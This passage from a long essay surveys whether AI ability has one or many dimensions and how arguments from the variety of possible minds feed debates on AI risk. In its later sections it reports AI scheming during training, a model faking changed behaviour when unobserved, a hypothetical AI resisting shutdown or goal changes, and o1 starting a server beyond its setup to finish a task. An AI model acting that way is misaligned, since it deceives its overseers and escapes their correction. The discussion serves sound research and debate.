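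Size and release date therefore explain part of the general factor, but much of it remains unexplained. When Kearns built a model of the scores in which size influences ability, he got two large factors instead of one dominant one. They accounted for 41 and 36 per cent of the shared variance. But nearly the same two factors appeared when he left size out and only converted the scores to a different mathematical scale, so the split may be due more to the conversion than to size.

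Removing the effect of time also removes real improvement, because a model from 2026 is better at most tasks than one from 2023. The statistics can't show why it is better. Epoch AI describes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, a developer raises one underlying ability and the model improves at everything. In a "contingent" world, abilities are separate, but developers pay to improve each one because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in either world. Epoch AI took the Claudiness component as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents and its models had not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a result.

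Krakauer argues that the general factor is already breaking up. For models released between March 2023 and March 2024, it accounted for 92 per cent of the variance in scores on four benchmarks. For models released from September 2024, many of which work through a problem step by step before answering, it accounted for 64 per cent. But the later group had only four models, which he acknowledges is too few to confirm a change. Correlations also shrink when all the scores are near the top of a test, as they were on some of these older benchmarks. When he added models to the sample one at a time and kept the earlier ones, the factor's share stayed above 90 per cent.

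He also subtracted the largest component from five benchmarks and found that seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. He took this to mean that the general factor hides specialisation, but the subtraction would produce a similar average in almost any data. When five tests have nearly equal weights, a model's five remainders must add up to roughly zero, so a high remainder on one test forces lower ones elsewhere and the average correlation comes out close to −1/4. The pattern within the remainders is more informative. Competition mathematics still correlated with graduate-level science (0.59), and simple arithmetic problems with short programming tasks (0.53).

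### One number and an uneven profile

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives each AI model one number. It combines 41 benchmarks, but hardly any model has taken all of them. If one model has taken benchmarks A and B and another has taken B and C, their results on B show how the two models compare, and their other results help show how hard A and C are. Epoch AI uses many such overlaps to place models and benchmarks on a common scale. The expected score on each benchmark rises along an S-shaped curve as a model's number increases. On this scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, is at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from 2025, is at 150.

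Epoch AI justifies using one number because benchmarks mostly rank models in a similar order, and the scores expected from that number match the real ones well. Zhu tested a similar idea by hiding one benchmark at a time and predicting its scores from the others. For the four benchmarks that imitate paid work, a simple average of the other scores explained 77 per cent of the variance, and three factors explained 81 per cent. The three factors did better only with methods that add up weighted scores, which also fitted best. The simple average did better with methods based on decision trees.

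Gregory Lewis, in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (2026), criticizes the index because, as with IQ, the size of each interval depends on modelling assumptions. Going from 130 to 140 may not be the same improvement as going from 140 to 150.

GPT-5 has a single overall score, but its abilities are uneven. Haznitrama and colleagues gave it and nine other models three tests that psychologists use on people, with no worked examples. One was a version of Raven's Progressive Matrices, in which the test-taker finds the rule behind a grid of patterns and fills the gap. On computer-generated text grids, GPT-5 got 54 per cent right when it chose from eight options and 60.5 per cent when it wrote its own answer. Nine people averaged 43 and 44 per cent respectively on the same kinds of item.

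Another test hides objects in boxes, and the player has to find them without opening boxes that can't contain one. Scores run from 0 to 1, and pointless moves lower them. The researchers gave the models a record of every earlier move and limited their output to 8,192 tokens (short pieces of text) per turn. GPT-5 scored 0.63 when it saw the boxes only as a picture, and 0.99 when it also had a text description. People with a record of their moves averaged 0.98 across all versions. GPT-5 therefore did as well as people or far worse, depending on how the researchers presented the game. Newer models will score differently, and a larger output limit might have helped GPT-5 too.

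Test scores can show a strong general factor across models even when each model is much better at some tasks than others. If three models score 50, 70 and 90 on text tasks and 10, 20 and 30 on pictures, their scores correlate perfectly, and one number can rank them without losing any information. A person who scores 60 on text and 95 on pictures beats the weakest model on both tests but beats the strongest only on pictures. A single index can therefore describe the differences among the models accurately without showing where the person ranks among them.

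In 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o correctly answered about half of the hard multiple-choice science questions in a benchmark called GPQA, where most people do little better than guessing. It solved fewer than one in ten of the coloured-grid puzzles in ARC-AGI, most of which an ordinary person can solve. Because the order reverses between the two tests, giving GPT-4o and an ordinary person one score each would rank them wrongly on at least one test. Newer models have closed much of the gap on the ARC-AGI puzzles, so how often such reversals occur changes from year to year.

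### Measuring eighteen abilities

The ADeLe Team explains that factor analysis may miss abilities because it relies on differences between test-takers. If every pupil in a class can walk, they all get the same mark on a walking test and no walking factor appears. The same happens with a flying test, which none of them can pass. An ability that all the models of one generation have, or all lack, will not show up either, though one they lack may appear a year later when some models acquire it. The team applies the same criticism to the ECI, whose scale depends on which models and benchmarks are in the data.

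Their alternative is to choose the abilities in advance. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), by Zhou, Pacchiardi, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, published in *Nature* in 2026, rates how much each test question demands on 18 scales, such as reasoning, attention, or knowledge of a particular science. Written instructions define each level of a scale, so the ratings do not depend on which models take the test. The researchers then measure how a model's success rate falls as demand rises on each scale, which gives 18 ability levels instead of one.

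They used these profiles to predict whether each of 15 language models would correctly answer questions from kinds of task the prediction method had not seen. Given a question that a model got right and one that it got wrong, the method gave the first a higher chance of being answered correctly 73 to 85 per cent of the time, depending on the model. Guessing would achieve 50 per cent.

The 18 scales do not prove that there are 18 separate abilities, because the researchers chose the number and a model's levels on different scales may well rise together. Their results support the narrower claim that a model's profile helps to predict which questions it will fail, which an overall score leaves out. Benchmark names can also mislead a factor analyst into thinking a set of tests is more varied than it is. The ADeLe Team compared what the designers of 14 benchmarks claimed to measure with what the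 questions demanded, and found no overlap for nine of them.

### What would count against many dimensions?

Nearly all the models in these studies are language models that learned from overlapping collections of internet text, and most have a similar architecture. A general factor found among them may therefore not extend to other kinds of AI. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaGo, which beat the best human players at the board game Go but could do nothing else. Adding a few hundred such programs to the sample would lower the correlations between benchmarks, because excelling at one task would be a poor predictor of performance on the others.

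A defender of the single scale can reply that it is meant for systems that can do many things, and that AlphaGo is a narrow system. Testing this claim requires several kinds of broad system to compare, and so far there are people, a few of the more versatile animals, and language models. People and language models differ in which tasks are hard for them. Haznitrama and colleagues ranked their test versions by difficulty for people and for each of ten models. Only the rankings for GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro agreed with people's about as closely as people's agreed with one another. The rankings for the other eight models showed no agreement with people's or ran in the opposite order. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro were also two of the strongest models, so broad systems might become more alike as they improve.

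The many-dimensions view would be much less plausible if tests of unusual skills, which developers have not trained their models for, still correlated strongly with the general factor after analysts corrected for release date and size. Epoch AI proposed a test of this kind, but pointed out that outsiders don't know what was in the training data and so can't be sure which skills are unusual. Haznitrama and colleagues reported one relevant result, a correlation of only 0.09 between scores on the picture version of Raven's matrices and the average of standard benchmarks. But they had ten models at most, so the true correlation could be anywhere between about −0.6 and 0.7.

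If developers trained a model on one narrow skill, such as coding, and it improved just as much at unrelated ones, such as judging distances in photographs, that would also be evidence of one general ability. It would be better evidence than any correlation, because scores can rise together when developers improve many separate abilities at the same time.

The most direct evidence would come from giving the same wide set of tests to people, animals and several differently built AI systems. If nearly the same ranking appeared on almost every test, a single scale would be a good summary of minds with broad abilities, even if those minds worked in very different ways. Researchers would have to choose the tests beforehand, because the ranking can depend on which ones are included.

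## How did the variety of possible minds become an argument for AI risk?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, then at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in California, considered all possible minds, not just the existing ones that researchers can test, and concluded that nobody should expect a powerful AI to resemble a person. Yudkowsky (2006) set out the idea in a draft chapter on AI and global risk, and he returned to it in a June 2008 essay, *The Design Space of Minds-In-General*.

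In the chapter he asked readers to imagine a map of possible minds. A tiny circle in one corner contains all humans, a larger but still tiny one around it contains all life on earth, and the rest of the map is for other kinds of mind. The 2008 version leaves out the circle for living things. Humans are a dot inside an ellipse of transhuman minds, which might be much cleverer than us but would still in some sense be people. Around the ellipse is a region of posthuman minds, which includes anything a transhuman might grow into, and beyond that are stranger minds, including many possible AIs. Natural selection is outside the map because it produces eyes and wings without thinking.

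Yudkowsky thought it was a mistake to ask what "AIs" will do, because the question assumes that AIs form a natural class, a group whose members are similar enough that we can learn about the rest by studying a few. He thought humans were such a class, but he compared the term "Artificial Intelligence" to a word for everything that isn't a duck. That word would cover things as different as teapots and Norway, so studying some of them wouldn't help us predict what the others will do.

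The map has no coordinates, so it is hard to place anything on it. One commenter on the 2008 essay asked where cats would go, since their brains have many of the same parts as ours. Another noticed that Yudkowsky counted what a human brain does as a mind, excluded evolution, and was undecided about AIXI, the ideal agent that no computer can run. That commenter suggested giving up the word "mind". So the map still separates minds from everything else, the kind of division Sloman wanted people to stop making, and Yudkowsky gave no test for what counts as a mind.

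His best-known comparison has a similar problem. He wrote that a person might resemble a petunia more closely than one AI design resembles another. Humans and petunias share a lot of molecular machinery, but if we compare what they do, two chess programs are more alike than a person and a petunia. The distance between two minds depends on which features we compare and how much each one counts, just as a ranking of minds depends on weights.

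### Why humans have so much in common

Yudkowsky had a biological reason for making the human dot so small. Suppose a mechanism in the body needs ten genes, and half the members of a species have any given one of them. If having one gene doesn't affect the chance of having another, only 1 animal in 2¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024, has all ten. Natural selection does little to favour a gene that is useless without the other nine when so few animals have them. Complex mechanisms therefore have to evolve gradually, with each gene becoming common before another that depends on it can spread. As a result, members of a species share complex mechanisms such as wings and differ in smaller ways, such as how smooth their feathers are.

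He thought the same was true of the machinery behind human feelings, and cited evidence that people in every known culture experience joy, sadness, disgust, anger, fear and surprise. Because our ancestors shared this machinery, they could predict one another by imagining themselves in the other person's place. This method works badly for anything with a different design. Artists for old science fiction magazines sometimes made this mistake when they drew a giant insect carrying off a woman in a torn dress, as if insects were attracted to women.

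People imagine nonhuman minds as having human limits even when they know better. In a 1996 experiment that Yudkowsky described, Justin Barrett and Frank Keil told people about a superintelligent computer whose sensors covered every square centimetre of the earth. When participants retold stories about the computer or answered questions about them, they tended to treat it as if it were in one place and did one thing at a time.

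An engineer can put ten interdependent parts into a machine at once, without waiting for each to spread through a population, so the biological explanation for why humans share emotions and motives gives us no reason to expect them in an AI. But an AI without human motives could still be harmless, so Yudkowsky needed further premises to show that it would be dangerous. He argued that intelligence had given humans power over stronger animals, so a more intelligent machine might have great power over us. He also wrote that not knowing how to build a friendly AI was not deadly "if you know you don't know", but he feared that developers would assemble algorithms that worked, without understanding why, and then assume that the result would be friendly.

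The variety of possible minds is an argument for choosing designs carefully. No procedure can correctly predict, for every possible program, whether it will multiply two numbers. Yet engineers build chips that multiply reliably, because they choose designs they understand.

### Two to the trillionth power

In the 2008 essay, Yudkowsky argued that it is risky to generalise about minds. He considered only minds whose makeup can be described in a trillion bits or fewer. There are roughly 2 to the power of a trillion such descriptions, a number with about 300 billion digits. He concluded that a claim about all of these minds has that many chances to be false, while a claim that at least one of them has some property has that many chances to be true.

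A commenter replied that none of these minds can work out, for every computer program, whether it will eventually stop. Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this, so there is no exception among two to the trillionth minds. The number of cases doesn't matter when a claim follows from the definitions. For example, there are infinitely many even numbers above two, and none of them is prime.

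Another reader pointed out that Yudkowsky had limited himself to "almost any kind of logically consistent property". This limit answers the counterexample but makes the huge number less important. Showing that a certain kind of mind is possible requires showing that its properties are consistent, and the size of the space doesn't help with that.

The number also exaggerates how much minds vary. Most strings of a trillion bits don't describe a mind, and many of the rest describe nearly identical ones. Yampolskiy proved that there are infinitely many minds by imagining one with a favourite number, copying it, and changing the copy's favourite number to the next one up. If minds are that easy to multiply, most minds in a vast collection could have the same goals and differ only in trivial memories.

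The part of the counting argument that survives is a warning not to make predictions about an AI merely because it is intelligent. Yudkowsky drew this conclusion himself. He wanted people to discuss the effects of a mind's particular makeup, because some other possible mind would behave differently.

### Intelligence and goals

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, turned the variety of possible minds into a thesis about goals. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) describes human minds as a small, tight cluster in the space of possible minds. Bostrom's example is the political philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill, who seem very different to us, but if their brains lay side by side, we might not be able to tell which was whose. He admits in a footnote that differences that look small can have large effects.

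Bostrom thought an AI could be stranger than an alien. An alien would have evolved, so it might well care about food, injury or its offspring, but an AI need not. Its only final goal, the one thing it pursues for its own sake, might be to count the grains of sand on Boracay. Bostrom thought such an AI would be easier to build than one with human values.

Nick Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis* is that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. He allowed exceptions, since a very simple system might not have enough memory for complicated goals, and an intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He drew intelligence as an axis on a graph, but that doesn't settle whether the thesis needs a single scale.

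Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end. That definition makes the thesis plausible, because the same skill can serve different ends. A satnav can find the quickest route to a hospital or to a bank that the driver plans to rob. Bostrom also drew on David Hume's view that beliefs don't move anyone to act without a desire. If Hume was right, an agent might know everything about morality and still not care about it.

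An agent might fail to see that its goals are irrational or wrong and still be very good at achieving them, and that skill is what matters to the people in its way. Bostrom discussed an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. Even if this attitude is irrational, the man could plan brilliantly. Bostrom also allowed that there may be moral facts that would motivate anyone who fully understood them, but an agent could be highly capable without that understanding.

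The picture of human minds as one cluster in a larger space of possible minds gives the orthogonality thesis limited support. It removes one reason for doubt, since the highly intelligent beings we know may all have roughly human concerns only because they are all of one kind. It doesn't show that the rest of the space contains every combination of intelligence and goal. Bostrom argues for that from his definition of intelligence and his reasoning about motives.

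Bostrom needed another thesis to explain why strange goals would be dangerous. According to his *instrumental convergence thesis*, agents with very different final goals will often have reason to pursue some of the same intermediate goals. A sand-counting AI can't count any more sand if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to keep itself running. It also has a reason to stop anyone from giving it a different goal. An AI could therefore come into conflict with people without hating them. Yudkowsky had warned against generalising about all minds, and Bostrom claimed only that many intelligent agents would be likely to behave this way.

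Bostrom also warned that some combinations of intelligence and goals might be possible but hard to build. He thought people might predict an AI's goals from what its designers intended or, if it was a digital copy of someone's brain, from that person's goals. So in 2012 one of the argument's main proponents already accepted that an AI's origin matters, and that the variety of possible minds doesn't show what any particular AI will be like.

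### Which minds will people build?

In the comments on the 2008 essay, Phil Goetz agreed that the space of possible minds is very large but rejected the comparison with petunias. He argued that living things share some molecular parts but use them like Lego bricks, to build very different things. He compared the essay's reasoning to arguing that, because every English document contains the word "the", two works of literature from different countries might be less alike than *Hamlet* and a restaurant menu. When a reader asked why they couldn't be, Goetz replied that they could be but usually aren't.

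Yudkowsky showed at most that an AI could be extremely unlike us. To estimate the risk, we also need to know which AIs people are likely to make. Knowing that something is a teapot helps us predict its properties far more than knowing only that it is not a duck. The AIs that a few companies build by similar methods may, like teapots, have enough in common for us to make useful predictions about them.

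Other readers took this up when MinibearRex (2012) reposted the essay for discussion. One compared all possible AIs with the much smaller set that a few tens of thousands of researchers might produce in the near future, but acknowledged that even this set might be spread over a large region. When someone doubted that anyone would create and torture simulated people, given how few possible programs do this, another reader replied that the proportion was almost irrelevant because nobody picks programs at random. He added that people might choose such a program deliberately, or arrive at it through a small mistake while trying to build a friendly AI.

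Developers who aim at human values are more likely to end up near them than a random draw from the possible minds would suggest, but a near miss could still be very bad. A medicine with one wrong ingredient is closer to the right medicine than a random mixture of chemicals, and it can still kill the patient.

In a published reply to Yudkowsky's *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Colin Allen (2012) agreed that engineers explore a tiny fraction of the possible designs. He added that engineers, like evolution, modify what they already have, and asked where people hoping to build a friendly AI should begin. A superhuman AI developed from self-driving cars might be dangerous in different ways from one developed from military robots. Allen also criticized Yudkowsky for citing nothing more recent than 2004 and leaving out newer proposals for well-behaved machines.

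A different objection is that intelligent minds might end up with similar values wherever they start. One commenter on the 2008 essay offered what he admitted was a rough sketch of this argument. He said that social species would learn to cooperate because cooperation benefits individuals who meet repeatedly. He also argued that intelligent beings would come to see their own preferences as arbitrary and become more egalitarian. But even if cooperation benefits equals, it may not benefit a machine that can easily get what it wants without us.

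He also suspected that it would be harder to build an AI that makes paperclips than one with human values, because "paperclip" is a complicated idea. Someone answered that about a hundred bytes could describe the shape, and he asked in what language. The reply was a recipe in English for bending a ten-centimetre steel wire into three half-circles, which is short only for a reader who already knows English. Legg and Hutter's measure has the same problem, because how simple a description is depends on the language. So the claim that most simple goals are bad for humans also depends on what counts as simple.

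### Counting the ways training could go wrong

People who apply the counting argument to modern AI usually count the goals that a training process could produce. Joe Carlsmith, an AI safety researcher, used a version of it in a report on *scheming*, in which an AI behaves well during training so that it can pursue other goals later. Many different goals could give an AI a reason to scheme, while an AI that does well in training without scheming needs fairly specific goals, so other things being equal, training should be more likely to produce a schemer.

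Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, replied that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks never learn anything general. In one experiment, researchers trained a network to add numbers of up to four digits, showing it only 992 of the 100 million possible problems. Each answer is one of 19,999 whole numbers, so the number of ways to answer those 992 problems correctly and the rest arbitrarily is 19,999 multiplied by itself more than 99.9 million times. Almost all of these ways give wrong answers to nearly all the other problems. If training picked among them at random, the network would fail on new problems, but networks do learn to add.

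Networks can learn solutions that fail on new examples. Belrose and Pope cited an experiment by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who rewarded networks for doing badly on examples outside the training set. The networks still answered nearly all the training examples correctly, but did no better than chance on new ones. Ordinary training avoids such solutions, though they are often close to the ones it finds.

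Belrose and Pope blamed the principle of indifference, the rule that we should give every possibility the same probability when we have no reason to favour any. The rule is a problem because we can divide up the possibilities in different ways. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates this with a puzzle from the mathematician Joseph Bertrand. Suppose a triangle with three equal sides is drawn inside a circle, with its corners on the circle, and then a random straight line is drawn across the circle. The puzzle is to find the chance that the line is longer than a side of the triangle.

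If we choose the line's two ends at random on the circle, the answer is 1 in 3. If we choose a radius and draw the line through a random point on it, at right angles, the answer is 1 in 2. If we choose the line's midpoint at random inside the circle, the answer is 1 in 4. Each method treats its own possibilities as equally likely. The question has no answer until someone says how the line is drawn, and the chance that a "random" AI has friendly goals may also have no answer until someone says how the AI is chosen.

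The best reply to Belrose and Pope, made by the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger and others, is that their comparison should count the settings of a network's internal numbers, because many settings can produce the same behaviour. Suppose a machine has ten on/off switches. If a simple rule depends on only three of them, the other seven can be in any position, so 2⁷ = 128 of the 1,024 settings produce it. Only one setting produces a complicated rule that depends on all ten. If we set the switches at random, the simple rule is 128 times as likely as the complicated one.

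Counting programs can be consistent with a network that learns to add, because a short rule for addition leaves far more settings free than memorising does. A program that memorises 992 answers needs about 14,000 bits to store them, at roughly 14 bits each. It can answer the remaining problems in any way, but all the memorising programs together have to share the settings left over after those 14,000 bits. On this way of counting, we should expect networks to learn general rules, although the settings of real networks are not chosen at random.

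The revised counting argument might still favour schemers. One commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay noted that "the goal is" is a shorter instruction than "the goal is helpfulness". If training leaves the rest to chance, an AI could end up with any of countless goals, all of which would fit the training results, because an AI clever enough to deceive its trainers would give the answers they wanted. Another commenter was not persuaded and asked why training wouldn't favour the simplest goals over a random one.

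Belrose and Pope rejected the idea that an AI has a slot for a goal. They argued that an AI learns many habits for different situations, and that we describe some patterns in its behaviour as goals. They imagined a hospital system that asks a language model for operation plans and picks the one least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. If it compared an enormous number of plans, they expected it to choose something odd, such as endlessly cleaning the operating theatre, rather than a plot to blackmail the hospital. They concluded that the chance of scheming appearing spontaneously was perhaps 0.1 per cent or less.

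Their objection to counting doesn't justify such a low figure, because if counting is no guide to the probability of scheming, it can't show that the probability is small. They based the low figure on other claims, such as that training favours smooth behaviour over a sudden change when the AI finds that no one can stop it. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* is more cautious, and its author accepted in the comments that a counting argument can be some evidence, though it is weaker evidence the less it resembles how people actually train AIs.

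Defenders answered that friendly goals would be rare however we divided the possibilities, unless we built a preference for them into the division. The author replied that of all the strings of DNA that could produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse, hardly any would produce legs, but evolution has produced legs many times. In *Counting Arguments and AI*, SE Gyges compares the AI argument to the creationist argument that a working protein is too rare for evolution to have found, since neither AI training nor evolution searches at random.

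The comparison with evolution doesn't settle the matter, though, because a process that selects for legs may not select for kindness. Training selects for behaviour that scores well. The dispute is about whether it also selects for goals that people would want in a much more powerful machine, and counting possible minds can't resolve that.

In a 2023 study by Langosco and colleagues, an AI learned to play a video game in which the coin it was supposed to collect was always at the right-hand end of the level. It learned to go right, whether or not the coin was there. Training had produced the wrong goal, as the counting argument would suggest, but moving the coin in just a couple of per cent of the training games corrected it. The researchers could do this because they knew which wrong goal to test for, and the AI wasn't capable enough to hide it.

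### Do human texts make an AI human?

When Yudkowsky drew his map, nobody had built a system like today's large language models, which learn first by predicting enormous amounts of text, most of it written by people. This training makes them far from a random draw from the space of possible minds. Belrose and Pope argued that we can predict such an AI's goals from the behaviour in its training data, since it learns to imitate that behaviour.

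A commenter on *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* who defends counting put the chance that a superintelligent network with random settings would be friendly, for illustration, at 1 in 10⁹⁹⁹⁹. Starting from a model trained on text raised it to about 20 per cent, and further training to perhaps 50 per cent. He said these were just the first numbers that came to mind. Still, the final estimate in his example depends almost entirely on facts about training, and hardly at all on the size of the space of possible minds.

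But a model can imitate what people write without thinking as they do. To predict text, it has to continue a saint's letters and a swindler's equally well, so it must cover a range of characters that no single person has. An actor can play a murderer convincingly without wanting to kill anyone, and the actor's own motives may be hard to guess from the performance. Even if training kept AIs similar to humans, that would not make them safe, because some humans are tyrants.

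The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy thinks language models are in a different part of the space of possible minds from humans, but connected to us. In an October 2025 interview quoted by Willison (2025), he said that developers were building "ghosts or spirits" rather than animals, because training imitates what people have put on the internet and doesn't repeat evolution. He thought these systems could and should be made a bit more like animals over time.

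Karpathy gave more detail that November in *The space of minds*, which describes animal intelligence as a single point, or a little cloud, in a large space of possible minds. Animals evolved under pressure to survive in a dangerous world, which favoured fear, curiosity, the pursuit of status and an ability to understand one another. Language models are shaped by different pressures. They first learn to imitate text, then practise tasks that earn rewards, and developers choose among versions partly by how much users like them, a pressure he connected with flattery. He attributed models' failures at easy tasks, such as counting the letters in a word, to the absence of a pressure that animals face, the risk of dying if they fail at something basic.

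Karpathy used the space of minds to warn that people who think of a language model as an animal will predict its behaviour badly, not to argue that AI will kill us. His warning is close to Yudkowsky's original point about anthropomorphism, but he drew his conclusion about one kind of AI from the way people make it.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares draw a much darker conclusion in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). According to *Unfalsifiable Stories of Doom*, an essay by critics of the book, Yudkowsky and Soares hold that AIs trained by anything like current methods will have preferences very different from ours, and that once these AIs are powerful enough, they will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those preferences. On a web page accompanying the book, Yudkowsky and Soares write that an AI would aim at something other than what its developers trained it for because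 "there are many ways to perform well in training."

This is a counting argument about the results of training, so it is narrower than Yudkowsky's 2008 argument, which relied on the number of minds that someone could describe in a trillion bits. In 2025 the podcast Clearer Thinking introduced its interview with Soares, *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?*, by asking whether anyone can predict entities that are "grown" rather than "crafted". Yudkowsky had feared in 2006 that developers would create an AI without understanding it, and now he could point to a method that works largely that way.

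The book also cites the behaviour of current models. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* describes a model that kept its original behaviour when it had reason to think it was unobserved, which suggested it had only pretended to change. In another case, researchers asked OpenAI's o1 model to retrieve files by breaking into computer systems, but had forgotten to start one of the servers. The model found an open port, started the server itself and completed the task.

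These cases are evidence that models can resist changes to their behaviour and persistently get around obstacles. They are weaker evidence that the models have alien goals, since a person with ordinary goals might do both. The critics complained that the chapter on this subject contains almost no empirical research supporting the claim that current training produces alien motives. They accepted that nobody can be expected to produce an unfriendly superintelligence as evidence, but they wanted the theory to make testable predictions about earlier systems.

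### What happened to Sloman's programme

Yampolskiy connects this argument to Sloman's. His survey starts from the 1984 paper, quotes Yudkowsky's description of the map, and includes a diagram based on it. He doesn't claim that Yudkowsky got the idea from Sloman, and Yudkowsky's 2008 essay doesn't mention Sloman.

Yampolskiy also reports several other ways to classify minds. Ben Goertzel sorted them mostly by their bodies, such as whether a mind controls one body, several or a changing number. J. Storrs Hall used names such as "allohuman", for a system as capable as a human but in different areas. Kevin Kelly listed minds that might exist, including a very slow one spread over a great distance. Yampolskiy hoped for a new field, which he called intellectology, to study all such minds and measure their intelligence. He expected the field to highlight the "inhumanity of most possible minds"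 and the danger of putting them in charge of humanity.

The risk argument kept Sloman's idea that minds vary enormously but left out most of the detailed comparison he wanted. Yudkowsky's map shows that other minds could be very different from ours, but not which mechanisms they would have or lack. Some of Sloman's contrasts matter for AI risk. For example, a system with motives about its own motives might decide to change a harmful goal, while one with only the goal could not.

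Bostrom did some of this work when he discussed why an agent might change its own final goals. It might want to become more compassionate, want others to trust its promises, or need to free up the memory a rarely used goal takes up. Karpathy's comparison of animals and language models is also in Sloman's spirit. He described how their hardware, ways of learning and history differ, and used those differences to try to explain particular strengths and weaknesses.

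## Why did skeptics call superhuman AI a myth?

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, also believed that possible minds vary enormously, but he took this as a reason to worry less about AI. After his talks, people kept asking him whether computers would become so much smarter than us that they would take our jobs and resources and drive humans extinct. He answered in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, an essay published in the online magazine Backchannel in April 2017 and on his blog, The Technium.

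Kelly thought the fear of superhuman AI rested on five assumptions that nobody had evidence for. The first was that AI is already getting smarter than us at an exponential rate. He replied that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" means nothing. The second was that we will give AI a general-purpose intelligence like our own, but he held that neither people nor AIs have general-purpose minds. The third was that we can make human intelligence in silicon, but he held that cost will limit attempts to copy human thought in other materials. The fourth was that intelligence can grow without limit, but he held that no dimension of intelligence is infinite. The fifth was that a superintelligence could solve most of our problems, but he held that intelligence is only one ingredient of progress.

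Edward Felten, a computer scientist writing for Princeton CITP, pointed out that superintelligence could exist even if Kelly were right about all of this, because it only has to outperform humans. This reply applies to Kelly's arguments about silicon, limits and progress.

Kelly argued that only something close to human tissue, not silicon, would think in a very human way. Any general-purpose computer can imitate any other if it has unlimited memory and time, but no real computer has either, so a mind that runs on very different hardware may be too slow to count as equivalent. He added that the closer engineers got to a real brain, the more sense it would make to have a baby instead. His argument applies to artificial humans, but a machine that thinks differently from us could still outdo us, as calculators already do at arithmetic.

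Kelly noted that temperature, speed and other physical quantities are finite, and asked what evidence we have that humans are not already at the maximum of intelligence. He gives some evidence himself when he mentions that squirrels can remember where they put several thousand acorns and that search engines remember billions of pages. A reader of The Intrinsic Perspective similarly noted that nothing can go faster than light, but machines can stay far below that limit and still be very fast by human standards.

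Kelly's argument about progress was stronger. He used the word "thinkism" for the belief that only a shortage of intelligence holds progress back. Biologists have to wait for cells to grow, and physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. This is a good reason to doubt that a superintelligence would cure ageing in its first week. It is less reassuring about harm, because a machine could break into computers or deceive people without waiting for slow experiments.

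### A line from parrot to gorilla

Kelly complained that technical people, including Nick Bostrom, tend to draw intelligence as a single rising line with a small animal at one end and a genius at the other. He thought this picture came from the old idea of a ladder of nature. Every species alive today, including cockroaches and bacteria, comes from an unbroken chain of three billion years of successful reproduction, so none is more evolved than another.

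Kelly argued that if intelligence had one dimension, it should be possible to rank a squirrel, a cat, a horse, a gorilla, a dolphin, a blue whale, a parrot and an octopus from least to most intelligent, and he knew of no scientific evidence for such an order. He allowed that all eight animals might have the same general intelligence, as Euan Macphail had argued for vertebrates, but he said nobody had a measure that would show it.

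His test shows only that nobody has found the order, not that none exists. Researchers have never given all eight animals the same fair tests, and it is hard to imagine a test that both an octopus and a blue whale could take. Researchers did find one component behind five kinds of clever behaviour in 62 primate species, but the gorilla is the only primate on Kelly's list. His point about evolution doesn't settle the matter either, because species on a branching tree can still be ranked.

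Kelly replaced the single scale of intelligence with Marvin Minsky's picture of the mind as a society. Minsky's society was made up of small processes with no intelligence of their own, while Kelly's was made up of whole kinds of thinking, such as deduction, spatial reasoning and long-term memory. He counted the nerves of the gut as another kind. A squirrel, for example, combines a superb memory for places with other abilities that are weaker than ours. Kelly assumed that each kind of thinking is a continuum, so he kept the smooth scales that Sloman distrusted but used many instead of one.

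Kelly had been listing possible minds for years, and Roman Yampolskiy's 2014 survey already described some of them. The list in Kelly's essay, which comes from his book *The Inevitable*, includes a hive of very smart minds that doesn't know it is a hive, a mind that never forgets anything, even what is false, and a self-aware mind that can't solve general problems. Some entries are hard to reconcile with his argument. One mind can imagine "a greater mind" but can't make it. Another can create a greater mind that can create a yet greater one, and so on. If "smarter than humans" means nothing, it is unclear what "greater" means here, and the second mind would begin the runaway improvement that Kelly calls a myth. He could fairly reply that he was listing minds that might exist, without predicting that anyone would build them.

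### Is "smarter than humans" meaningless?

Felten split Kelly's main argument into two claims. He thought it was an open question whether machine intelligence must have many dimensions, but he rejected the claim that "smarter than humans" would then be meaningless. In his baseball example, a major-league centre fielder is better than him at every skill, so nobody has to weigh one skill against another to see who is the better player.

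One reader found the comparison helpful but questioned how far it applies. We know roughly which skills a centre fielder needs and can measure them objectively, but we may not know the component skills of intelligence. Without a complete list, nobody can be sure that one mind dominates another. This makes it hard to confirm that an AI is smarter than us in Felten's sense, but the claim is still meaningful, just as people can understand the claim that a suspect was alone in a house without being able to check every room.

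Kelly himself used the idea of dominance. He said that we don't call Google a superhuman AI, even though its memory is beyond ours, because we do many things better. He predicted that AIs would exceed us in many dimensions, "but no one entity will do all we do better." That prediction makes sense only if we know what it would mean for one entity to do everything better. So he can say at most that "smarter" has no definite meaning when each side is better at something.

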